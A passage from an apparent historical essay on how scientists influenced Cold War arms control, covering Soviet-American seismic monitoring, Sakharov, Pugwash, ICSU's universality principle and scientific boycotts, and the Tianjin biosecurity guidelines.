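Velikhov was a vice-president of the Soviet Academy of Sciences and a close adviser to Gorbachev. At a conference in Copenhagen that October, he proposed that scientists set up their own privately funded laboratory to detect explosions. "We do not need anyone's permission to make it," he said, according to von Hippel, Sagdeev and Cochran (2026). Thomas Cochran, a physicist at the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an American environmental group, was working on a similar plan. At a workshop in Moscow in May 1986, he suggested that the NRDC and the Academy jointly run seismic stations around each country's main test site, Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan and the Nevada Test Site.

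Velikhov needed government approval and spent a weekend seeking it before he signed for the Academy. The NRDC's *Nuclear Test Ban Verification Project Status Report* (1986) dates the agreement to 28 May and describes a plan for three stations in each country. *The Glasnost tours* (Hoffman, 2010) recounts that the Soviet military strongly opposed the plan. Some in the Politburo also strongly opposed opening a Soviet site unilaterally.

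On 25 June six senior officials sent the party leadership a memorandum on the plan. They included the foreign and defence ministers, a deputy head of the KGB and the president of the Academy. The party's Central Committee accepted their recommendations on 9 July. In *CPSU CC Resolution P20/42* (1986), it put Velikhov in charge of the Soviet side and told the propaganda department to arrange an interview with him in *Pravda* and a television report from one of the stations.

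American seismologists set up the first station that same day, according to *A New U.S.-U.S.S.R. Seismological Program*. The speed was probably deliberate. Von Hippel, Cochran and colleagues (2025), in *An appreciation*, recall that Velikhov had urged the Americans to come within about a month, long before a Soviet team could expect to enter the United States. Sending the Americans home would have been embarrassing once they had arrived with their equipment.

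Velikhov told reporters that the Soviet authorities had agreed to let scientists co-operate with the Americans independently, according to the July news report *Soviets to monitor U.S. nuclear tests on site*. This independence was a concession by the authorities, and to satisfy the military, the agreement required the Americans to turn off their monitors if the Soviet Union resumed testing.

The Americans also needed their government's approval to ship the seismometers, and the NRDC's chairman, Adrian DeWind, used his connections in the Reagan administration to speed it up. Soviet seismologists did not reach Nevada until 1988. But the NRDC had not needed the White House's consent to propose the project or sign the agreement.

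### What the stations measured

The team chose seismometers that could record higher frequencies than those normally used to study earthquakes, because explosions stand out better at those frequencies. In recordings made in Norway in September 1979, a distant earthquake appeared in the lower band, while a Soviet test of only half a kiloton produced a sharp peak in the higher one.

In Kazakhstan the seismologists first measured the background noise on a granite outcrop about 200 kilometres from the test site. They put the permanent instruments in boreholes 100 metres deep, away from noise at the surface. Later they set off chemical explosions to find out how well the local rock carried seismic waves, because the strength of a signal depends on the rock as well as on the size of the explosion. A treaty limited underground tests to 150 kilotons, and the two governments could not judge compliance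 without a good estimate of an explosion's size.

The project proved that Americans could run sensitive instruments close to a Soviet test site, and it produced data for designing a monitoring network, but it did not prove that such a network would catch a government trying to cheat. American opponents of a test ban claimed that the Soviet Union could weaken the signal 300-fold by exploding a bomb in a huge cavern. Von Hippel, Sagdeev and Cochran call that an exaggeration, but the stations never had to detect a hidden test. A treaty would also need monitors that the host government could not order switched off.

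The political effect was quicker. On 8 August 1986 Representative Edward Markey showed the first seismogram to the House of Representatives, which voted to halt American tests above one kiloton for a year if the Soviet Union kept to its moratorium. The measure did not pass the Senate, and Reagan continued testing, which suggests that verification was never his only objection.

One of the American participants told the Los Angeles Times, in *UC San Diego Seismologists*, that he strongly suspected the Soviet side had motives other than science, but he thought the experiments could still be valuable. The Central Committee had in fact ordered a publicity campaign, but the measurements were still useful.

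### Velikhov's dependence on Gorbachev

Velikhov had accompanied Gorbachev to Britain in December 1984, a few months before Gorbachev became leader. Afterwards, he could achieve only what the leadership would tolerate. In February 1987 he proposed inviting Americans to Sary Shagan, a secret test range where the Pentagon claimed the Soviet Union had lasers that could attack satellites. The Central Committee turned him down within five days. By Hoffman's account, its staff feared that visitors would see how old the equipment was. Velikhov finally took Americans there in July 1989, and they found lasers no more powerful than those Western factories could buy.

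Earlier that week Velikhov had brought them aboard a Soviet cruiser to measure radiation from a real nuclear warhead. Yuli Khariton, the senior Soviet bomb designer, had objected, but Gorbachev backed Velikhov.

In September 1987 Velikhov had also taken members of Congress to a radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia. Its location broke the ABM Treaty, as a Central Committee official had admitted in an internal memorandum nine months earlier. The visitors took more than 1,000 photographs, and nobody tried to stop them. This was the closest Velikhov came to reporting a violation, but he had permission, and the United States had already accused the Soviet Union of it. The Soviet government did not admit the violation until 1989. Velikhov could help foreigners examine a site they already suspected, which is much less than being able to warn them of a secret one such as Biopreparat's.

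Soviet scientists had some influence before Gorbachev, though he was much more receptive to them. In a 1989 article in Physics Today, Velikhov describes an early programme to build beam weapons against missiles. At Khariton's insistence, scientists gave the government a critical report, and the government stopped the programme around 1972. According to an American account in the same issue, talks between the two countries' scientists helped persuade Moscow to suspend tests of anti-satellite weapons in August 1983. Senior physicists probably had the most influence when they said an expensive weapon would fail.

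### Sakharov in exile and in Moscow

Because Sakharov had made essential contributions to the Soviet hydrogen bomb, the government gave him unusual latitude when he began campaigning for human rights. He won the Nobel Peace Prize in 1975. In January 1980, after he had denounced the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, the Politburo exiled him without trial to Gorky, a city closed to foreign journalists. The Soviet Academy of Sciences never expelled him, but his membership was not enough to end his exile.

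Gorbachev let Sakharov return in December 1986. Velikhov was planning a large international forum in Moscow for the following February, and those plans put heavy pressure on the Politburo to allow the return.

At the forum, Sakharov criticized his government's negotiating position. The Soviet Union was refusing to make deep cuts in nuclear weapons unless the United States kept to the limits of the ABM Treaty. Its main worry was the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), Reagan's plan to shoot down missiles partly from space. Sakharov wanted the Soviet Union to drop this condition. He compared SDI to the Maginot Line, the French fortifications that the German army went around in 1940.

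*Pravda* reported Sakharov's criticism of SDI but said only that he had "his own version" of how to halve nuclear arsenals. In *Of Arms and Reforms*, he complained that Western radio accounts were also imprecise and incomplete, so he published his speeches in full in the American magazine *Time*. Few Soviet citizens could have read them there, but the government could no longer control what foreigners knew of his views.

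The Soviet leadership soon dropped the condition. Von Hippel and colleagues think Sakharov helped persuade it, because he made the case in public and nobody effectively rebutted him. The physicists Velikhov and Roald Sagdeev had already put the same argument to Gorbachev. *Transnational Nuclear Arms Control during the Cold War* (Evangelista, 2023) also quotes Jeremy Stone of the Federation of American Scientists telling people in Moscow in April 1985 that disarmament would itself destroy political support for SDI. Sakharov's share of the credit is impossible to measure. But he could address the forum only because Gorbachev had ended his exile, and while in Gorky he had almost no means of influencing missile policy.

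### Refusing to do the work

In 1945 the physicist Pyotr Kapitsa quarrelled with Lavrenty Beria, the secret police chief who ran the Soviet atomic bomb project, and asked Stalin to release him from it. Stalin agreed and the project continued without Kapitsa, but he lost his institute the next year and worked for years in a makeshift laboratory at his country house. His complaint was mainly about how Beria treated scientists, so it is weak evidence of a moral objection to the bomb.

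Less famous scientists had fewer choices. Zilinskas writes that the secret police put microbiologists to work in prison, including Lev Zilber, who had proposed that viruses cause some cancers, and N. A. Gaysky, who had to develop a vaccine for an army laboratory.

Joseph Rotblat, later a founder of Pugwash, left the American bomb project in late 1944, when he learned that Germany was not building a bomb. American security officers suspected him of spying, but he went back to a university post in Britain and had a long career in medical physics. His refusal, like Kapitsa's, did not slow work on the bomb, but Rotblat suffered much less for it.

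### China's delegates to Pugwash

In 1955, Bertrand Russell and the French physicist Frédéric Joliot-Curie wrote to the Chinese geologist Li Siguang about the manifesto that led to Pugwash. They thought they were contacting a colleague, but the letters went to the foreign ministry and as far as the office of the premier, Zhou Enlai. Officials met and drafted replies in Li's name, but never sent Russell an answer. Li seems to have taken no part in the discussions.

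The theoretical physicist Zhou Peiyuan had more room to act. He represented China at the first Pugwash conference in 1957 and at others over the next few years, and used them to make scientific contacts. But the historian Gordon Barrett found in Chinese archives that senior Communist Party officials helped choose the delegates, shape their message and set their aims. According to his article *China's "People's Diplomacy" and the Pugwash Conferences*, those aims included winning over sympathetic foreign scientists and showing solidarity with the Soviet Union. In 1960 officials may also have hoped to open a back channel.

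A review of Barrett's book *China's Cold War Science Diplomacy* observes that Barrett portrays Zhou and his colleagues mainly as emissaries of the state, and also accepts his point that they gave real lectures and discussed real research while abroad. Both descriptions can be true. Zhou could judge a foreign physicist's work and befriend him, but the statements Zhou supported at Pugwash were mostly evidence of what Beijing wanted foreigners to hear.

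Other countries' delegates also served national purposes. Evangelista and colleagues note that American participants at times kept in close contact with the White House so that foreigners would take them more seriously. But those Americans could still publish articles attacking the president's policy, while Zhou would have lost his place in the delegation for doing anything comparable.

China stopped sending scientists to Pugwash after the Moscow conference of 1960 and did not return until the 1980s. Its relations with the Soviet Union were breaking down, so the Chinese government no longer wanted to display solidarity, and it was developing its own nuclear bomb, first tested in 1964. Personal ties from the 1950s could not keep Chinese scientists at the meetings once the government had lost interest, so foreign colleagues lost contact with them in the years when China was becoming a nuclear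 power.

### Weapons scientists and the letter of 2018

Later contacts involved people closer to the weapons programmes. Around 1980 the US National Academy of Sciences set up a committee to discuss arms control with foreign scientists. It began with Soviet scientists and later held regular talks with a Chinese group that included physicists from the nuclear weapons programme. In 2008 the American and Chinese sides published a joint English-Chinese glossary of nuclear terms. The glossary was modest but useful, because words such as "deterrence" can mean different things in the two languages.

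The Arms Control Association's *Physicists Built the Bomb, Urged Restraint Too* calls personal relationships between American and Soviet, and eventually Chinese, scientists essential to progress on arms control. That is a strong claim for China, where much less of the official record is open. Evangelista was more cautious in 2023, asking whether Chinese scientists have privileged access to their leaders and whether those leaders could act on scientists' advice if the security establishment opposed it. He added that Chinese and American scientists now have many other contacts, so arms control specialists stand out less than their Soviet predecessors did. His questions apply equally to the Chinese signatories of statements on AI risk.

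Chinese scientists showed in 2018 that they could speak out quickly, at least about a colleague. That November the biophysicist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose genes he had edited when they were embryos. Within about a day, more than 100 Chinese scientists had signed an open letter on the social network Weibo. They called the experiment crazy, said it would badly damage the reputation of Chinese science, and demanded an investigation and better regulation. The authorities began investigating almost at once, and in December 2019 a court sentenced He to three years in prison.

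The letter is good evidence that many Chinese biologists shared the norm against such experiments and would defend it under their own names. It is weaker evidence that they could oppose the state, because He Jiankui was a single researcher who had embarrassed the government, and officials condemned him too. Nobody knows whether the same people could have published a letter about a military laboratory. Officials also acted so fast that the letter may have made little difference to their decision.

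The case also shows how rarely scientists report a colleague, even in a democracy. Several American scientists knew of He's plans or the pregnancy before the announcement, and none of them made this public.

### Fast influence without a lasting hold

In the 1970s, political scientists who studied private cross-border networks expected them to matter mainly in democracies and on issues other than security. Outsiders seemed least likely to influence Soviet weapons policy. In a 1995 book chapter, *Transnational relations, domestic structures, and security policy in the USSR and Russia*, Evangelista set out to explain why Soviet and American scientists had influenced it.

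His explanation is that very few people made the decisions. A scientist who could reach one of them did not have to win over a legislature or the public, and once the leader had given an order, officials who disagreed generally carried it out. American scientists can approach officials and politicians more easily, but they compete for attention with many other groups. Risse-Kappen (1994), in *Ideas do not float freely*, writes that a network faces two separate hurdles, first gaining access to the political system and then building a coalition strong enough to win. In the Soviet Union access was hard to gain, but a network that had it could build a winning coalition fairly easily.

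Soviet scientists' influence depended on the leaders they had learned to work through, which made it easy to lose. In *The paradox of state strength* (1995), Evangelista found that after 1989, as those leaders lost authority, scientists were freer to promote their ideas but less successful in getting the government to implement them. Shevardnadze, the former foreign minister, said that people obey directives from above only if they share the leaders' interests or fear them.

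The history of nuclear testing fits this argument fairly well. Velikhov got from a signed agreement to a Central Committee decision in about six weeks, while American supporters of a test ban needed six years to turn the House vote into a law, which President George H. W. Bush signed in October 1992. But the Soviet Union resumed testing in February 1987, when Gorbachev decided his moratorium had gone on long enough. The American law ended testing and required the government to negotiate a complete ban, and the United States has kept to the resulting 1996 treaty without ratifying it.

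One apparent exception is the Nevada-Semipalatinsk movement, a public campaign founded in Kazakhstan in 1989, which helped to close the test site that the Americans had monitored. The Wilson Center's *The Nevada-Semipalatinsk Movement and the International Citizens' Congress* quotes Nursultan Nazarbayev, Kazakhstan's president, crediting the movement with a huge contribution. Activists with no patron in Moscow could therefore succeed after 1989, though they had an ally in a republic that was gaining power as the Soviet government lost it. Some results that Velikhov worked for also outlasted Gorbachev, because governments wrote them into treaties or, in the case of the Krasnoyarsk radar, dismantled the installation.

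Gorbachev may also have used the scientists more than they influenced him. Risse-Kappen hesitates to call the Soviet reformers an epistemic community, partly because their expertise gained recognition only when Gorbachev came to power and began to rely on them. A leader who picks his advisers can pick those who already agree with him. Scientists with quick access to the leadership can also use it to oppose restraint, as Ovchinnikov had done when he promoted biological weapons.

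### Dissent in democracies

Democracies have punished dissenting scientists too. J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had led the design of the first atomic bombs, was the American government's leading technical adviser on nuclear weapons for five years. His advisory career ended in 1954, after he had recommended against developing the hydrogen bomb (von Hippel 2024). The chemist Linus Pauling campaigned against nuclear weapons, and in 1952 the State Department refused him a passport, though he got one in time to collect the 1954 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. In both cases the government was trying to silence or isolate a critic, much as the Politburo did with Sakharov.

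But the punishments had limits that the officials who imposed them could not easily remove. In *Kent v. Dulles* (1958), the Supreme Court ruled that the State Department had no authority to refuse citizens passports because of their beliefs or associations. Velikhov knew the opposite situation. His memoir repeats a joke in which a lawyer tells a man that he has a certain right but cannot use it.

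A free press gives scientists a way around officials who will not listen. Pauling could put his case directly to American readers and voters, while Sakharov had to publish in a foreign magazine to correct *Pravda*. American scientists and activists also collected their own evidence about nuclear tests. In the Baby Tooth Survey, researchers tested children's teeth for radioactive fallout. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *How Science and Advocacy Ended Dangerous Nuclear Testing in the United States* cites the survey as an example of science shaping policy.

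Employers independent of the government may matter as much as courts, because they make it possible for scientists to refuse the government. Oppenheimer lost his security clearance but remained director of the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton, and Pauling was still a professor at Caltech. Cochran worked for a private group that could pay for a project the White House did not want. The Soviet state controlled almost every laboratory, so a scientist who fell out with it had almost nowhere else to work.

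These protections help least with secret weapons work. A government can withdraw a clearance without proving a crime, and few private employers need bomb designers. American scientists who report a secret programme may also face prosecution. Oppenheimer was free to speak and to resign, but he could not stop the hydrogen bomb, which the United States first tested in 1952, while he was still an adviser.

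## The international scientific unions and the rule that science is open to all

Pugwash usually invited a few dozen people to each meeting. Most scientists met their foreign colleagues at much larger congresses, run by international unions of physicists, chemists, astronomers and others. Governments could interfere with these congresses by refusing visas or disputing which countries belonged. The International Council of Scientific Unions (ICSU), which from 1931 brought the unions together with national academies, tried to limit this interference. In 2018 it merged with its counterpart for the social sciences to form the International Science Council (ISC).

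ICSU's main instrument was the universality principle, the rule that scientists may take part whatever their citizenship or politics. ICSU's predecessor, founded by the victors of the First World War, had shut out Germany and its wartime allies until 1926. Universality keeps scientists from rival states in touch when relations are bad, but it also makes it harder for scientists to restrain one another. Exclusion is one of the few penalties a scientific community can impose, and a union that promises to admit everyone has largely given it up.

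### The principle and its enforcement

In 1934 ICSU's president, George Ellery Hale, welcomed "the man of science in all countries" to its meetings, according to the encyclopedia article *International Council for Science*. His welcome left open who could represent a divided country. In October 1958 ICSU resolved to accept a genuine scientific body from any country or territory, under whatever government actually controlled it. Membership would not imply diplomatic recognition. *Globalizing Physics*, a history of the International Union of Pure and Applied Physics (IUPAP) edited by Lalli and Navarro (2024), includes the text of the resolution.

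In a resolution passed in Vienna in November 1963, ICSU promised to take "all measures within its powers" to let its members' representatives attend its meetings without political discrimination, as Physics Today's *ICSU and IUPAP* (1964) reported. ICSU also created a special committee on the problem, and its Standing Committee on the Free Circulation of Scientists grew out of that committee.

Later versions of the principle were broader: the statute in ICSU's *Terms of Reference for the Committee on Freedom and Responsibility* (2005) covers freedom of association, expression and communication as well as movement, and equitable access to data and research materials. In 2011 the members added ethical responsibilities for scientists, including a duty to recognize the possible harms of their work. According to Irwin, who reported on the change, this was the first time an ICSU statute had included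 such responsibilities. The current text, printed in the International Science Council's *A contemporary perspective on the free and responsible practice of science* (2021), keeps the duty to recognize harms. That duty is the closest the principle comes to restraint, but the text does not specify what a scientist should do after recognizing a harm.

ICSU's *Statutes of the International Council of Scientific Unions (Excerpts)* (1974) is more specific about visas and sets out a procedure that the chemists' union had recently adopted. Before agreeing to a meeting, a union should get written assurance from the local organizers that the host country will admit genuine scientists. Participants should apply for visas at least three months ahead. If the host has neither granted nor promised the visas a month before the meeting, the union should withdraw its sponsorship and plan no more meetings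 in that country until the situation improves. The committee's chairman and ICSU's secretary general were to record cases so that other unions could take them into account.

The committee could therefore protest, embarrass a government and advise others to stay away, but it could not order anyone to issue a visa. Losing a congress matters much less to a government that will not let its own scientists leave than to a host that wants the visitors and the prestige. When scientists were refused exit visas, ICSU could only ask its national members to lobby for them. The Soviet member was the Academy of Sciences, whose leaders needed the party's approval. Governments could also delay a visa instead of refusing it. Larkin Kerwin, IUPAP's secretary general in the 1970s, complained of visas that arrived after the conference had begun.

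### Beijing, Taipei and the International Geophysical Year

A committee of ICSU organized the International Geophysical Year of 1957–58, a worldwide programme of measurements of the earth and its atmosphere. The organizers badly wanted data from mainland China, and in 1952 they reportedly invited both the academy in Beijing and its Nationalist rival in Taipei.

*China and the International Geophysical Year* (Wang and Zhang, 2010) uses Chinese archives and diaries to explain what followed. Beijing joined the Geophysical Year in 1955, after the Soviet Union, and warned that it would find it difficult to take part alongside Taiwan. Zhu Kezhen, a Harvard-trained meteorologist who led the Chinese committee, enlisted 90 weather stations and had two new observatories built in Lhasa. By his account, the foreign currency for instruments was more than twice what the Nationalists had spent on all scientific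 research in a year.

In September 1956 Chinese scientists attended a planning conference in Barcelona. The US State Department was alarmed and prompted Taiwan to apply. The organizers felt they had to accept because Taiwan's academy belonged to ICSU. Their president, the British geophysicist Sydney Chapman, looked for wording that both sides could tolerate. In June 1957 he and his colleagues proposed dropping the word "national" from the list of participants and listing two Chinese committees, one in "Peking" and one in "Taipei".

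Zhu wanted Beijing to protest without withdrawing. He had already written that Beijing would not object to Taiwanese scientists attending the meetings if they accepted, even implicitly, that the People's Republic represented China. The foreign ministry insisted on leaving unless the organizers reversed their decision, and Beijing withdrew at the end of June, just before the measurements began. In a letter to the Soviet committee, now in the Wilson Center's digital archive, the Chinese side blamed an American scheme to create "two Chinas".

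Chinese stations went on measuring, and some of their data reached the programme's data centre in Moscow. But without foreign partners waiting for the results, much of the work of compiling them stopped. The monthly weather reports ended after September 1957, and by the following May no reports on earthquakes or the earth's magnetism had appeared. Wang and Zhang concede that these might not have appeared anyway. They also think the affair weakened moderates such as Zhu, who had to list it among his failures at a self-criticism session in 1958.

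The International Astronomical Union had much the same dispute. Liu (2018), in *The China crisis*, writes that the US government orchestrated Taiwan's application in 1958, when the island had few if any astronomers. The union's executive committee first postponed a decision, then admitted Taiwan by five votes to two. Beijing left in 1960, the same year it stopped sending scientists to Pugwash. Liu works in China and plainly favours Beijing's claim to Taiwan, but he also reports that leading American astronomers opposed their government's plan.

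In both disputes, the rule against political discrimination served a political purpose. Washington could be fairly sure that Beijing would leave if Taiwan was admitted, and the unions could say that they were only admitting another group of scientists. Although the rule was meant to include everyone, it helped keep China, the world's most populous country, out of the unions for about twenty years.

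The scientists could not solve this problem until the governments' positions changed. The United Nations gave China's seat to Beijing in 1971. UNESCO, the UN's cultural and scientific agency, which helped to fund the unions, then urged them to cut their ties with Taiwan. The geologists' union ended Taiwan's membership in 1976, and the geophysicists' union did so a year later. But ICSU welcomed Beijing while insisting that Taiwan keep its place.

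The international biochemists' union found an acceptable formula in 1979, the year Washington and Beijing established diplomatic relations. It listed two societies under the single heading "China" and identified one as located in Taipei. This allowed Beijing to say that there was only one China, while scientists in Taiwan kept their membership. The astronomers' union ratified a similar agreement in 1982.

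IUPAP did not reach an agreement with Beijing until 1984. According to Hu, Liu and Yin in Lalli and Navarro's volume, Beijing hardened its position in 1980, probably because the US Congress had passed a law committing the country to continued support for Taiwan. The physicist Tsung-Dao Lee, whom both sides respected, eventually mediated. Deng Xiaoping, China's leader, approved Lee's proposal on 3 October 1984, and the union's president signed an agreement with Beijing's delegate five days later. The unions deserve credit for their patience, since they kept writing to Beijing through years of refusals and had a formula ready when the politicians would accept one.

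### East German scientists after the Berlin Wall

NATO countries did not recognize East Germany or its passports. An East German who wanted to visit one of them needed a temporary travel document from an office in West Berlin staffed by American, British, French and West German officials. After the Wall went up in August 1961, the office issued far fewer of these documents, and in January 1962 NATO confirmed that the restrictions applied in all its member states.

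Simone Turchetti, also in Lalli and Navarro, reports that as a result no East German physicist could attend an IUPAP conference on semiconductors in Exeter in July 1962. Gustav Hertz, one of the country's most famous physicists, could not go to Copenhagen to present a medal to Niels Bohr's wife.

IUPAP's president, the Indian physicist Homi Bhabha, wrote to NATO's chief science official, who never replied. In the spring of 1963 the union's secretary general, Pierre Fleury, went to see NATO officials and told Bhabha that they would make no progress that way. Meanwhile, ICSU's president lobbied academies and embassies.

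The Western powers then offered to admit East Germans who joined an "all-German" delegation with West Germans. Some travelled to a geophysics meeting in California on these terms in August 1963. Nine others missed a crystallography congress because the East German government considered the condition discriminatory and refused to let them go. Both sides were now using scientists' travel to argue about whether there was one Germany or two.

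The dispute eased that November, the same month as ICSU's Vienna resolution. West Germany proposed dropping the all-German condition if East German visitors stayed out of politics, and NATO agreed. In 1964 more than 300 East German athletes and scientists received travel documents, although France and Italy still turned many down.

Turchetti gives the unions credit only for drawing attention to the ban, which seems right. Denmark was harder for NATO to ignore than Bhabha was, because it was a member and its ambassador complained that the restrictions were causing an outcry at home. Danish scientists were among those protesting, so they probably achieved more through their own government than the unions did by approaching NATO directly.

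### Soviet exit visas and the Western boycotts

The Soviet Union decided which of its scientists could go abroad, and it regularly kept dissidents and Jews at home. Jewish scientists who applied to emigrate often lost their jobs and then waited years for an answer. ICSU's visa procedure helped these scientists little, since their own government was blocking them. By the late 1970s some Western scientists were refusing contact with Soviet institutions in protest.

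They acted mainly on behalf of three prisoners: the physicist Yuri Orlov, the biologist Sergei Kovalev and Anatoly Shcharansky, a computer specialist and campaigner for Jewish emigration. *The Helsinki Forum and East-West Scientific Exchange* (1980), the Commission on Security and Cooperation in Europe's record of a congressional hearing, shows that the protest had spread to the Association for Computing Machinery, a large American professional society, and a group of 2,400 scientists. Both had suspended scientific contact until the Soviet Union released their colleagues.

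The hearing took place on 31 January 1980, just after the invasion of Afghanistan and Sakharov's exile to Gorky. The Federation of American Scientists was proposing a pledge to refuse official exchanges with the Soviet Union until Sakharov returned. Representative George Brown wanted to halt official visits by Soviet scientists for a year and ask Americans to postpone theirs. But he insisted that each American should follow their own conscience, because he did not want Washington to control scientific contact as Moscow did.

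Supporters of a boycott thought normal exchanges rewarded the Soviet government, which chose the delegates, learned what Western laboratories were doing and gained prestige, while the people foreigners most wanted to meet were in prison. Brown and seven colleagues told the Soviet chief prosecutor that communication benefits science "only if it involves exchange between equals". They had a point, since contact with Western biologists had done nothing to restrain Yuri Ovchinnikov.

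Opponents of a boycott could reply that it mostly hurts scientists who did not make the policy and cannot safely protest against it, and that it removes the foreigners who might ask about a prisoner or notice something odd in a laboratory. Some critics wanted Americans to stay away from an international scientific forum in Hamburg that February, but Philip Handler, the president of the US National Academy of Sciences, went and spoke. National delegates then sent Brezhnev a telegram urging him to let Sakharov return.

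Neither the boycotts nor the telegram brought quick results. Orlov, Shcharansky and Sakharov were not freed until 1986, when Gorbachev wanted better relations with the West. Jewish emigration, another of the protesters' concerns, fell from about 51,000 people in 1979 to fewer than 1,000 in 1984. The boycotts clearly did not force the Soviet government to give way, but the fall in emigration does not show that they backfired, because the general collapse in East-West relations probably explains most of it.

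The boycotts may have helped over time. By 1986 Sakharov's exile embarrassed the Soviet government, partly because it wanted foreign scientists to come to Velikhov's forum in Moscow. A boycott is more likely to work when the other side values the contact and believes it will resume after a concession.

A complete boycott would also have done serious harm, because it would have ruled out the seismic stations in Kazakhstan, which Americans began setting up while Sakharov was still in Gorky. The Federation of American Scientists seems to have understood the harm a complete boycott could do. Its pledge covered only official exchanges, and its director, Jeremy Stone, still went to Moscow in 1985. Refusing ceremonial and official contact while continuing private talks on weapons was probably the best available compromise.

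These boycotts were about human rights, not dangerous research. Exclusion can punish a violation only after someone has discovered it, so it was no use against Biopreparat before Pasechnik defected.

### Whether the unions restrained research

There is no good evidence that ICSU or its unions ever stopped a dangerous line of research. They kept contact possible, but for two decades they failed to do even that with China. Their members agreed on who could take part in science but had no common policy on which work to avoid. ICSU's member academies also included scientists who advised on weapons or built them.

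IUPAP never officially endorsed nuclear disarmament. In 1983, when NATO was about to deploy new American missiles in Europe, East German physicists and the Soviet Academy of Sciences both sent IUPAP appeals against the deployment. ICSU issued a statement on scientists and peace the same year. The appeals followed Soviet policy closely, so they are weak evidence of what the physicists would have asked of their own governments.

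The Antarctic Treaty of 1959 is the best argument for a link between the scientific unions and restraint. Peter Gluckman, president of the International Science Council, said in June 2022 that the work of its predecessors had eventually led to the treaty. Scientists from rival countries had worked in Antarctica during the International Geophysical Year, and their governments wanted to preserve the arrangement. The treaty bans military bases and nuclear explosions there and lets members inspect one another's stations. But governments negotiated it, and they gave up little by demilitarizing a continent where they had few military interests. The treaty also protects research rather than limiting it. The People's Republic of China, which had withdrawn from the Geophysical Year, did not join the treaty until 1983.

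### Russian scientists since February 2022

When Russia invaded Ukraine, the ISC condemned the invasion but did not exclude Russian or Belarusian scientists. Gluckman said he had consulted widely and concluded that splitting the scientific community would be "catastrophic in the longer term". He expected scientists to help rebuild relations after the war, as they had in the Cold War, and feared for cooperation on climate and other shared problems. He called broad scientific sanctions blunt tools that would harm science without clearly working as sanctions, though he acknowledged that his hopes for science might be naive.

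Some Ukrainian scientists wanted Russian scientists excluded. In *Global science community condemns Russian invasion of Ukraine* (2022), the Kyiv physicist Maksym Strikha called for "a complete boycott of the Russian academic community", in which Western journals would reject papers by Russian authors and international teams would drop researchers with Russian affiliations. The Committee of Concerned Scientists (2022), an American group that has defended persecuted scientists for half a century, opposed such penalties. It pointed out that thousands of Russian scientists and science journalists had signed an open letter against the war and were being punished for it by their government. A ban based on affiliation would punish them again. But many Russian university rectors publicly supported the war, and the International Science Council's policy does not distinguish between them and the people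 who signed the letter.

Other bodies took intermediate positions. The International Mathematical Union (IMU), which had planned to hold its 2022 congress in St Petersburg, moved the lectures online and its general assembly to Helsinki. Russia lost the prestige of hosting, but Russian mathematicians could still take part. This was close to the remedy ICSU had recommended in 1974, which penalized the host country and not its scientists. The union did not think it was abandoning universality. According to IMU's *Principle of freedom*, its executive committee decided that same February that everyone acting in its name should agree to abide by the ISC's principle.

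CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, went further, though it is an organization of governments rather than a scientific union. It let its cooperation agreements with Russia and Belarus expire in 2024, so several hundred scientists could no longer take part through Russian institutes. Even this break was incomplete, because CERN kept its agreement with an international institute at Dubna, near Moscow.

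The physicists' union, IUPAP, came closest to linking openness with restraint. In a 2022 resolution, it said it saw no reason to bar Russian scientists as long as their work met the ethical standards of science, for example that it "does not contribute to weapons capabilities". This condition is unusual for a scientific union and probably unenforceable. IUPAP cannot inspect Russian laboratories, and if it applied the condition equally, it would have to exclude many American, Chinese and European physicists too.

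### Restrictions between the United States and China

Gluckman also complained in June 2022 that scientific ties between the United States and China were coming under political pressure, even in non-sensitive fields. He accepted that countries have always kept some defence and security knowledge to themselves, but he objected to restrictions that go well beyond such knowledge.

The International Science Council's 2021 paper similarly says that fear of economic espionage has led governments to adopt policies that may prevent researchers from working with colleagues in certain countries. It also warns that labelling knowledge in fields such as computer science as dual-use can stifle communication and collaboration. An undated note for the ISC's General Assembly, *Concerns about visas*, says that host countries increasingly refuse entry to scientists from certain places, which it does not name.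 The unions can respond by moving their own meetings, but the main AI conferences are outside the unions and make their own decisions about venues and sanctions.

For dual-use research, the ISC's paper recommends a "careful and nuanced approach" based on international standards within each discipline, with diplomacy where national security is at stake. Such standards could give scientists from rival countries a common basis for withholding some work while sharing the rest. But scientists in each discipline would first have to agree on what is dangerous, and the principle of universality provides no criteria for deciding that.

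## The Tianjin guidelines, a biosecurity code drafted by Americans and Chinese

Biologists have tried to write a common standard for dual-use research. In 2021 scholars at Tianjin University in China and the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security in the United States agreed on the Tianjin Biosecurity Guidelines for Codes of Conduct for Scientists, a set of ten principles for preventing the misuse of biology. They worked with the InterAcademy Partnership (IAP), a network of more than 140 academies of science, medicine and engineering. Agreeing on any text was an achievement while the two governments were quarrelling over the origins of Covid-19, but it is much less clear that the guidelines restrain anyone.

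### From a Chinese draft to a joint text

China first raised the idea of a code of conduct at a BWC meeting in 2008. It returned to the subject in 2015, with Pakistan's support, and a year later the two countries put a full draft, written by scholars at Tianjin University, before the treaty's eighth review conference. Their *Proposal for the development of a model code of conduct* (2016) asked governments to adopt a model code or to let later meetings approve one. The conference did not adopt the draft, and China and Pakistan submitted a follow-up paper in 2018.

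In June of that year the university, the Chinese foreign ministry and the BWC's small secretariat held an international workshop in Tianjin. Ljupčo Gjorgjinski of North Macedonia, a former chairman of the BWC's meetings, suggested naming the proposal after the city, according to *Tianjin Biosecurity Guidelines for codes of conduct for scientists* (Wang, Song and Zhang, 2021). The idea of a code also had support among scholars in Britain. Shang and Dando (2020) argued that the pandemic was a good moment for governments to agree on a code under the BWC, as China had proposed.

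The joint drafting began in January 2021. The InterAcademy Partnership's *IAP endorses Tianjin Biosecurity Guidelines* describes "close liaison" with both the US State Department and the Chinese foreign ministry. Peter McGrath, the partnership's coordinator, wrote and edited parts of the text. The group drew on the 2016 draft, a biosecurity statement the partnership issued in 2005, and the Hague Ethical Guidelines for chemists. It presented drafts to outside experts at two online workshops, on 8 April and 26 May, and finished in June.

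Accounts differ on how many countries took part. *Developing Ethical Standards for Life Science Researchers*, from the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, counts 21 scientists and other experts from 15 countries at the first workshop. The Tianjin scholars count 16 countries, China's later letter to the United Nations gives 21, and the InterAcademy Partnership reports comments from more than 20. The larger figures may include people who commented outside the workshops, or someone may have confused 21 participants with 21 countries. By any of these counts, a fairly small group of invited experts wrote a code meant for biologists everywhere.

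### What changed between 2016 and 2021

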